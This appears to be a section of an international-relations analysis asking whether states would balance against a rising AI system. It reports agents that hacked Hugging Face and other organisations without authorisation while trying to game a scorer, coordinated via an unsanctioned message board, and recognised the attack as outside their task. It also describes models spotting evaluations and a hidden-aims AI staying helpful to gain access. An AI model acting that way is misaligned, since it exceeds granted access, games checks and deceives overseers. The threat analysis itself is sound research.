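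The company eventually took land, which an AI system might never want to do. But Levy and Thompson list constitutional order with territory among the things states protect first, and invasion is only the traditional way to overturn it. A system that could decide who held office, or make officials do what it wanted, would threaten a state's independence without changing its borders. Governments used to looking for armies might not see this as the same kind of danger. Angell defended British sea power because it did not interfere with political freedom, and an AI without territory would deserve the same defence only if it did not interfere either.

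### An AI system as the nearest neighbour

The opposite reading is that AI is nearer than any previous power, because so many people already use it. OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, or roughly one person in seven. Many carry its software on their phones and consult it about their health or work. No foreign power has ever had daily conversations with so many of another country's citizens.

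Counting users measures one kind of nearness, the number of people the system deals with and could try to persuade. It doesn't measure what the system could damage. An agent that can read a company's email, change its programs and make payments has far more direct reach than a chat application that sees only what its user types, even if few people talk to the agent. The number of organisations that have given AI agents that kind of access would be more useful for judging the threat than OpenAI's 1.2 billion users. The share of public code changes that programmers make with Anthropic's tool is a little closer to such a measure, because other people later run some of that code.

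A software system's usable strength falls with barriers to access, much as an army's falls with distance. Such barriers include a password the system doesn't have, a network with no outside connection, or a person who must approve each action. Physical distance hardly matters, because sending a copy of a program to the other side of the world costs almost nothing. One could redraw Boulding's diagram with the number of barriers on the horizontal axis. A system outside a well-defended network would then be far from it, even if both were in the same building. If the network's owner had installed and trusted the system, the distance would be zero wherever its hardware was.

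Installed software is like the troops in Europe that Boulding preferred to a larger total force. A less capable system with access to many control rooms could do more harm than a highly capable one with access to none, so a government that tracked only the most capable models might miss more dangerous ones.

Pickering's measurements that differ by direction are also relevant, because access is often lopsided. Suppose a hospital in Kenya depends on a model that runs in the United States. The model can reach the hospital's records at once, but the Kenyan government can't easily reach the model, because the machines are abroad and belong to a foreign company. If the government judged the model had become dangerous, it could cut the hospital off from it, but it couldn't shut the model down without American help.

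A threatened state usually can't move away from its rival, as Poland can't from Russia, but an organisation can still remove an AI system's software or disconnect its network. Much of the connection between countries also runs through a few physical lines. Paine notes that submarine cables carry about 99% of international communications traffic. A government could in principle close the ones that land on its shores, but this would also stop payments, phone calls and most of a modern economy. Likewise, a hospital that had dismissed its clerks would struggle without the software that replaced them. The longer people depend on a system, the harder it becomes for them to disconnect from it. A government could help keep that option open by requiring vital services to practise running without AI, which would be a cheap form of internal balancing.

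### A distant fleet and a power grid

If distance matters because it makes harm harder, an AI system with wide access counts as very near, even though it has no territory. The sea-power reading is more about how people judge threats. They are used to dangers with a place of origin, and a useful program on their own phone doesn't seem to have one. Pickering mentions a finding that murderers tend to be people their victims know. Someone may be in most danger from the people they see every day and not be alarmed by them.

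Suppose astronomers detected a fleet that would reach Earth in twenty years, and its crew had announced a plan to conquer the planet. The fleet couldn't hurt anyone yet, and it would be farther away than any power that has ever threatened a government. Governments would still probably start to arm and to talk to each other within weeks, though some would be tempted to leave most of the expense to others. Boulding's gradient wouldn't reassure them, because a fleet that carries its supplies and weapons with it may be as strong on arrival as it was at home.

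Suppose a utility installed software last year to balance supply and demand across its power grid, and the software has aims of its own and could shut the grid down in seconds. Measured by how easily it can do harm, it is as near as anything can be. But the engineers see a product they chose, bought from a known company, that has worked well every day since. They are unlikely to think of it as a power at all, let alone one that has crossed a border.

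Intrusions by human hackers suggest that governments can learn to see software as near. In December 2015 attackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months unnoticed in the power companies' networks. In February 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the warning, so five governments treated hidden software as a shared threat without waiting for a blackout. But they already regarded China as a rival, and the access was illicit from the start. The grid software would have no familiar enemy behind it and no break-in to discover.

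The fleet alarms people because they know its aims, and the grid software doesn't because nobody suspects it of having any. Actual distance has little to do with either reaction. The argument that an AI without territory would "score low" on proximity is therefore half right. Such a system might well seem a remote threat, and since Walt's theory is about what states perceive, that could be enough to delay a coalition. But seeming remote would not mean the system was unable to do harm.

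Distance would matter again as soon as people learned the truth. They would have twenty years to settle their quarrels, share the costs and build weapons against the fleet. The utility might have no time at all, and its engineers would have to work out whether they could run the grid without the software before they dared to remove it. If they couldn't, they would be in something like Finland's position, and might prefer to accommodate the system.

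## Offensive capability: what AI systems have shown they can do

The grid software is alarming because it could switch off the electricity. Proximity gives a power the opportunity to do harm, but it also needs the means, and Walt treated offensive capability as a separate factor. He meant a state's ability to threaten another's sovereignty or survival without unacceptable losses. This ability can be far greater than the state's aggregate power would suggest. North Korea's economy is tiny beside South Korea's, but the North has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul.

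An AI system could likewise have almost no money or hardware of its own and still be able to break into important systems, because an intrusion needs few resources.

The phrase "at acceptable cost" needs a slightly different meaning for software. A state that attacks risks its soldiers, and its cities if the victim retaliates, while an AI system that fails loses a running copy that can be replaced using only computing time. The main risk for the system is that people notice, because they can then shut it down, retrain it or isolate it. Its offensive capability therefore depends heavily on how much harm it could do before anyone noticed.

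Walt thought a state's offensive capability could lead other states to resist it or give in to it. Neighbours of a state with a threatening army have a strong reason to unite against it. But if the army can conquer quickly, a weak neighbour may see little point in resisting, because its allies would arrive too late. An attacker that works in hours could also discourage resistance in this way.

### Telling attack from defence

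In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence. If defending is easier, a state can make itself safe without frightening its neighbours, for example by building fixed forts. Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was one in which attacking is easier and the weapons look alike. Even a state that only wants safety will then arm in ways that alarm others, and each side has a reason to strike first.

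The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In land war, a rule of thumb is that invaders need three times as many troops as the defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus on who has the advantage in cyber conflict, though many people think attackers do. He also found that people use the phrase "offence-defence balance" for several different things, including the likelihood of war, the money each side has to spend and the damage that attacks do. Estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million.

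Jervis's second question, whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, is hard to answer for software. Programmers who fix a flaw and attackers who exploit it both have to find it first. General-purpose AI makes the distinction harder, because the same model can protect one hospital's network and attack another's. Analysts can tell a tank from a bunker in a satellite photograph, but they can't tell from a photograph of a data centre whether the machines inside are being used for attack or defence. Developers train the public versions of their models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still have the underlying skills, and testers regularly switch off the safeguards to measure those skills.

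### Cyber attack

The best public evidence on cyber attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes hacking tasks rated by how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. They succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could barely measure their limits. The estimates for the strongest models are also uncertain because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or longer.

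AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small network that nobody is defending, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

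In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

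AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's staff probably know as much about these models as anyone outside the companies that make them, so if they underestimated the next few months' progress, most governments would presumably make worse predictions.

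The simulated network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

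AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version of a model. It is a better guide to what a rising AI system could do, because such a system might be willing to do things that the public version would refuse.

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which the company's 2025 safety framework had defined as roughly the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra won every completed run of Zero Energy while Sol never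 won, so their similar evasion scores suggest that the lack of a security team in those runs mattered a good deal.

### Persuasion and biology

An AI system could also threaten a state by influencing its people. AISI, with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, published a study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the right instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The most effective methods filled the conversation with factual claims but also tended to make those claims less accurate.

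These are large effects, but changing someone's view of a political issue gives far less power than controlling a government. The volunteers had agreed to a conversation, and in real politics they would also hear from rivals, friends and newspapers. However, an AI system might not need to persuade a whole electorate if it can persuade the one engineer who can approve its access to a network. The study didn't measure whether an AI system could do this.

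Biological weapons are the capability that could most clearly threaten a state's survival, and the evidence on them is the most divided. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work related to making viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

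The trial is only partly reassuring. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The models it used were also about a year and a half old by the end of 2026. The result is relevant to a rising AI system because such a system would need human accomplices for physical work, and the trial suggests that in 2025 AI could not reliably enable unskilled people to do difficult laboratory work.

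### Attacks that nobody ordered

In all of these tests, people asked the models to do the task, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attacking agents appeared to be looking mainly for clues to how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

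The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said that its customers' data were unaffected. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. OpenAI later locked away the model that had driven most of the attack.

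During one of its own evaluations, AISI found "19 distinct instances of unsanctioned action" by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, but it knew of no actual harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that AI agents read confidential business records in India while being tested. None of the affected organisations noticed, and the government learned of the intrusions from the AI companies. By then, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems, and OpenAI had apologised for an intrusion into an Australian government website.

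The Indian cases did little harm, but they may be the most worrying for anyone hoping that a coalition would form in time, since the victims found out only because the companies chose to tell them. If a system acted for itself, its developer would have no reason to report it until the developer noticed what it was doing.

### What makes a capability look like a threat

Armies and fleets alarm people partly because they are hard to hide. Before the First World War, anyone could watch Germany launch battleships. In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to order four or six in response, and eventually ordered eight.

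Governments' cyber weapons are much harder to see. Lohn considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Jervis collected. According to these, cyber capabilities are hard to observe directly, attacks are hard to warn of, and the advantage comes from using a capability rather than possessing it. A government that reveals a flaw to frighten its rival also gives the rival a chance to fix it, so governments usually keep such flaws secret.

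Outsiders can see some of what AI systems can do because their makers and public institutes publish test results. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 out of 12 runs. But the results have so many qualifications that a government reluctant to worry can find a reason not to, and the tests don't cover every important model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's internal use only, so a foreign government couldn't have tested it or known how strong it was.

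Test results, like data centres, could count towards the strength of several parties, and officials have mostly focused on criminals and hostile states. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks in which people used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. A Swiss agency called these cases a shift in the threat landscape.

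A government can therefore be very alarmed by what AI can do without seeing an AI system as a threat in Walt's sense. It will improve its networks and hunt for hackers, which is useful internal balancing against any intruder, human or not. But this won't produce a coalition against an AI system, because most of the evidence so far has drawn attention to the people using the software.

### Does an accident count?

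On 9 March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It flew more than 100 kilometres beyond the border without anyone shooting it down, and it killed nobody. India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The accident was real evidence that an Indian missile could reach Pakistani territory, but it was little evidence of India's intentions.

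Walt separated capability from intentions, so the Hugging Face attack should raise estimates of AI's offensive capability even if a badly run test explains it. The test conditions were artificial in that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set them hacking exercises, but the agents got into real servers belonging to a company that had not agreed to be a target.

The missile comparison breaks down because a malfunctioning missile goes where its guidance sends it, whereas the agents chose their own target after working out that Hugging Face might be useful. OpenAI (2026) first described the event, on 21 July, as a "security incident during model evaluation", which suggests a containment failure. A week later, Fortune (2026) still reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. That reading is hard to maintain because METR's investigation found agents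 that had recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. By late August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and analysing failures in its models' behaviour as well as its security.

Accurately calling something a testing error can still lead people to underrate it. A stronger barrier solves the problem if the only error was a weak barrier, but if agents also look for ways around barriers whenever a task is hard enough, existing barriers become less adequate as agents become more skilled. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That counts against the explanation that a weak barrier was the only problem, although a simulation can't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

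### Can defenders keep up?

On the evidence so far, AI systems are already very good at breaking into computer systems. This ability costs little to use and improves within months, and hundreds of agents have coordinated an attack on their own initiative. It is also spreading to models anyone can download. AISI found in July that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

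The skill could still be called narrow, because most of the real intrusions exploited old weaknesses, such as passwords left in public code. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports the Indian agency's finding that AI exploited these weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do. Organisations have known how to fix such weaknesses for decades, but many still haven't done it.

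Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and the British government is already trying out advanced models in its cyber defence. Lohn sets out nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asks how AI would change each. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the network, can watch everything on it, and can keep spare systems ready. He concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer for the whole field.

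Defenders have traditionally had time to notice an attack before it does damage, but that advantage does seem to be shrinking. In the criminal campaigns that the Indian agency investigated, the time from entry to damage fell from days to a few hours. A defender with AI monitoring might respond as quickly, but a small hospital with nobody on duty at night would not.

The strongest sceptical argument is that nothing AI agents did in 2026 came close to threatening sovereignty or survival, which is Walt's standard. Lohn notes that many scholars regard the effects of cyber attacks as small and reversible, and that Russia has relied mainly on conventional weapons in Ukraine. An attack on many power grids and banks at once could do greater and more lasting damage. But nobody has shown that AI agents could carry one out against active resistance, so it remains uncertain whether they could meet Walt's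 standard.

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that the attacker and the defender are different parties. That is reasonable if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a bank that has a better one. But if the danger is the model itself, a bank that relies on copies of it for protection has let a possible attacker into its network. Lohn counts attackers' illegitimacy as an advantage for defenders, but software that the bank installed to protect its network would be there legitimately. It would have an insider's access, and Lohn notes that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill. The bank could use an older, weaker model that it had more reason to trust, but that model might not be able to stop the newest attackers.

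## Perceived intentions: how a helpful AI is judged

A bank that lets an AI model guard its network is trusting the model not to act against it. In Walt's terms, this is a judgement about intentions, which he thought was especially important when states choose allies. He argued that even a state with modest capabilities can provoke others to balance against it if they see it as unusually aggressive. His example was Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, a country of about four million people whose conduct led Egypt, Israel, France and the United States, among others, to coordinate their responses.

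In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some of its users and urged a newspaper reporter to leave his wife. The chatbot could do almost nothing except write messages, but Microsoft limited the length of its conversations within days. Companies have since given far more capable models access to their records with much less alarm, perhaps partly because these models are more polite.

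The argument that no coalition would form in time assumes that people will leave a helpful AI alone because it looks harmless.

### Mearsheimer's case for assuming the worst

The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks no state should rely on its reading of another's intentions. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that a state can count its rival's tanks but can never be certain what its rival wants. Intentions can also change quickly, so a friendly government may give way to a hostile one. Because trusting the wrong state could be fatal, he thinks a prudent state prepares for the worst and gathers as much power as it can, though he doesn't claim that every state is hostile.

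Defense Priorities draws a milder conclusion from the same uncertainty: no state can safely count "solely on the goodwill" of others. A state could follow that advice and still treat a friendly neighbour differently from a menacing one, which is roughly Walt's position.

An AI system's intentions should in some ways be easier to study than a government's. A developer can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times, and examine the calculations inside it, which no foreign ministry could do with Gaddafi. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its file, and developers replace their models every few months, so a judgement about one version may not hold for the next.

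If people applied Mearsheimer's rule to AI and assumed the worst about a system's intentions, they would restrict any system strong enough to hurt them, however helpful it had been. In practice, many organisations give an AI system more access after it has behaved well for a few months. Mearsheimer could reply that these organisations see the system as a tool rather than a power, so they don't assume the worst about it. His argument would apply only once people accepted that the system might have aims of its own.

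### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), published eight years before his article on attack and defence, Jervis studied how states form beliefs about each other. He distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning the parties have agreed on, openly or tacitly, such as a diplomatic note promising peace. Honest and dishonest governments can send the same note. An index is evidence that observers believe has a real connection with what an actor can do or wants to do, such as a secret war plan that a spy has stolen. This connection makes an index harder to fake.

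Much of what people see of an AI's character is signal. Developers train models to write in a friendly and considerate way, and a model with hidden aims could write the same way. Useful work is somewhat different, because a correct diagnosis actually helps the patient. Such work is a good index of the system's competence but a poor index of its aims, because good conduct by a system that is still too weak to do otherwise shows little about what it would do later.

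A better index would be something the system didn't control, or something it did without knowing it was being watched. Engineers can read the working notes that many models write before they answer. They can also give a model an apparent chance to cheat and see whether it does. METR's finding that some agents had recognised the Hugging Face attack as outside their task was evidence of this kind.

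Jervis warned that actors will try to manipulate an index once they learn that others rely on it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. A model that can tell the difference might behave better during tests. Developers can also make an index unreliable by accident. Training a model until its working notes look harmless may only teach it to write harmless-looking notes.

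### When a promise of restraint is believable

A costly signal is an act that shows an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used the idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep those divisions there. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser argued along similar lines that a state can show it only wants security by choosing defensive weapons or accepting limits on offensive ones. This is harder to do with software, because the same software can often be used for both attack and defence.

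*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to powerful AI, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about a government that controls AI, not an AI system that acts for itself, but in both cases a party that may soon be much stronger wants weaker parties not to strike first.

They describe four kinds of cost that could make a promise believable:

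- Sunk costs, which the actor pays at once whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is partly a cost of this kind.
- Instalment costs, which it pays in the future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Costs from tying its hands, which it pays only if it breaks its word. A public promise works this way if breaking it would ruin the actor's reputation.
- Reducible costs, which it pays at once but can recover by behaving well. A country might place assets in escrow, for instance, and lose them if it attacked.

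An up-front loss and a penalty for attacking affect AI systems differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any AI system, and that a hostile system would gain another 100 by attacking once it was strong enough. Requiring an up-front loss of 5 would not distinguish a harmless system from a hostile one, because both would accept it. Requiring a loss of 20 would be worse than useless, because only the hostile system would accept it, expecting to gain 110 in total. A penalty above 100 that applied only if the system attacked would remove the hostile system's reason to attack, and the harmless system would never incur it.

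Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about states. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will copy any sunk-cost signal and wait. Gorbachev's military cuts were convincing because they removed some of the means of attack, not merely because they were a sacrifice.

By this standard, an AI's everyday helpfulness is very weak evidence of its intentions. Customers pay for the work, so the system gives up nothing by doing it. Even if it did give something up, the loss would be the same whatever it did later. A hostile system would have at least as much reason as a harmless one to be useful, because people give useful systems more access.

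Reputation provides a little more reassurance. A company whose model betrayed its users would lose customers, so it has a strong reason to keep the model well behaved. But this restrains the company, and a system that had escaped the company's control would lose nothing if the share price fell. Patell and Guest expect reputation to be a weak restraint even on a state, if it has a decisive strategic advantage, because others could no longer do much to punish it. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to an actor that has become far stronger, which they call the power shift problem.

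They also describe a type shift problem: an actor's aims can change, either because new officials take over or because power changes the old ones. The equivalent for AI is a new model, and the problem is harder because the current model may help build it. Even if a government managed to satisfy itself that the current model was restrained, it would also need to know that the model would pass on that restraint.

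The strongest reassurance in Patell and Guest's account is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes an attack impossible. A developer might build AI systems that lack the dangerous skills, or that would refuse to use them whoever asked. Anyone sure of such a guarantee would have nothing to fear from those systems. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to check both the known systems and whether secret ones exist. Even an AI with no obviously threatening skill could use general research ability to develop new weapons. The more helpful a system is at research and programming, the harder it is to guarantee that it couldn't do harm.

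Helpfulness does meet one of their conditions. Patell and Guest point out that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance if it already doubts that the United States could gain a decisive advantage or would use one to destroy it. Modest evidence might then be enough to keep it from attacking. Many people have similar doubts about AI systems, including whether such systems have aims at all, so years of good service could easily reassure them. Being reassured by weak evidence can help two nuclear powers avoid a war, but it makes people less likely to recognise a rising AI system early.

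### Present gains and later dangers

States have often helped a rising power even when they couldn't tell what it wanted. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein explains that cooperation brings benefits now, while the danger is years away and may never come. Leaders therefore cooperate and put off a damaging confrontation until they know more. The rising power is usually happy to wait too, because it is getting stronger. European governments cooperated with Germany under Bismarck after 1871, and came to see it as a pressing danger only after his successors began to act more aggressively.

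A tax office that uses an AI system could face the same choice. Suppose the system saves $50 million a year and the responsible minister expects to be in office for three years. The minister can count on $150 million in savings and must weigh that against a danger that nobody can quantify, which would probably fall on a later minister. Renewing the contract therefore looks sensible every year, even as the office becomes more dependent on the system.

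A government that expects a rival to take the gains it refuses will find waiting even more attractive than Edelstein's reasoning alone implies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans think their country needs to develop AI, and to do so faster than China.

His account also gives a reason to expect an earlier response. Germany took decades to become a danger to its neighbours, but AI systems improve within months, so the long term may arrive while the same minister is still in office. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to wait, but they would still need evidence of the system's intentions. Germany's neighbours could observe its actions in Morocco and its shipbuilding, whereas a patient AI system might show its users only more good work.

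### Power justified in accepted terms

Stacie Goddard puts more weight on how a rising power explains itself. In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), she argues that a rising power meets less resistance if it justifies its expansion by principles that other states already accept. It does best when it appeals to several audiences at once. When Prussia went to war with Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein in 1864, Bismarck appealed both to treaties that conservative governments valued and to German national feeling, and the other great powers let Prussia win.

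In 1938 Hitler demanded the German-speaking Sudetenland in the name of self-determination, a principle that British leaders found hard to reject. When he occupied Prague in March 1939, he could no longer claim to be uniting Germans, and Britain guaranteed Poland's independence later that month.

AI can attract support in the same way. Hospitals hear that it will speed up diagnosis, finance ministries that it will bring growth, and generals that it will help them keep up with China. Companies now supply most of these justifications, but a model could also justify itself to each user privately and in different words. Diplomats could compare what Bismarck had told their governments, but users seldom compare their chatbot conversations. An inspector with access to the developer's records could, however, compare far more conversations than any diplomat could.

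Human control may be the principle people care about most. An Associated Press-NORC poll, described in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that about eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A system that openly refused to shut down would break the principle that had made it acceptable, as Hitler did when he occupied Prague. If Goddard is right, tolerance could then end within weeks. But this would require a public breach that nobody could explain away, and a system that kept obeying in public would not commit one.

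### How people see AI

Edelstein and Goddard explain why people might tolerate a rising AI, but many people are already uneasy. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In March, a Quinnipiac University (2026) phone poll of 1,397 adults found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from the previous April (Birnbaum, 2026), while 34% expected more good than harm.

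Elsewhere people are often less worried. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that almost equal numbers of people are excited by AI and nervous about it, and many are both. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks. Governments trying to form a worldwide coalition would therefore face publics with quite different views.

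Few of these worries are about an AI with hostile aims. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Asked to explain in their own words, they mostly mentioned false information, misuse by bad people, and too little control and regulation. Many Americans also worry about the intentions of foreign governments. In a Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

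The CBS News poll comes closest to measuring what Walt meant by perceived intentions. It surveyed 2,051 American adults in mid-September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents who worried about AI acting on its own could have been thinking of a malfunction, so the answers don't show how many people believe an AI might want to hurt them.

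The most dramatic results also depend heavily on wording. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% thought this at least somewhat likely. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026 instead asked about the level of risk. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Someone could think extinction "somewhat likely" one day without thinking the present risk is high.

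Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked more directly what sort of thing people think AI is. They surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, before the hacking incidents of 2026. About 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", a third disagreed, and the rest took no side. Only a fifth thought the systems could tell right from wrong, yet 65% agreed that the systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. People don't normally hold a tool responsible, so many seem not to have decided whether AI is a tool or an actor.

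### The assistant and the industry

People are much more comfortable with their own use of AI than with AI in general. In the October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Eom and colleagues found that 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 24% saw it as that risky for themselves. Similarly, Americans have long disliked Congress while re-electing their own representatives. A coalition would have to act against particular systems, which people tend to worry about less than AI in general.

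Frequent users have a better opinion of AI than non-users. In a 2025 Gallup survey reported in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71% of people who used generative AI every day saw AI as one more technology that humans would learn to use well, compared with 35% of people who never used it. In a June and July survey of 1,320 American adults, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years.

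This doesn't prove that using AI makes people trust it, since people who distrust it may avoid it. By age, the pattern is reversed, as younger adults use AI more but are now more negative about it. The Gallup survey found that 43% of adults under 30 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19% of older people. In the October poll, 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. Use is also growing without a matching rise in trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Katherine Ognyanova, who worked on the survey, said that using a tool is different from trusting it fully.

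Finding AI useful hardly softens some objections to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm privacy and data security, almost the same share as among non-users. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, although opinions of AI's overall impact barely changed. Among heavy users, 60% were opposed. In the Quinnipiac poll, the main reasons for opposing local data centres were electricity costs, water use and noise. People can therefore oppose data centres that would add to an AI system's power without having any view of the system's intentions.

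All of this evidence concerns the public, whereas Walt wrote mainly about governments, whose officials know more and face different pressures. Public worry might push officials to act, but mainly to regulate companies and deter foreign rivals, because those are the parties most people blame.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people judge others largely on two qualities, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can act on their intentions. These roughly match Walt's distinction between intentions and capability. People tend to admire those who seem both warm and competent, and to envy or resent those who seem competent but cold.

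In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023), participants rated AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests matched human ones, and as more competent when the systems worked without human direction. These ratings helped predict whether participants would cooperate with an AI system in a game where each side could gain by betraying the other.

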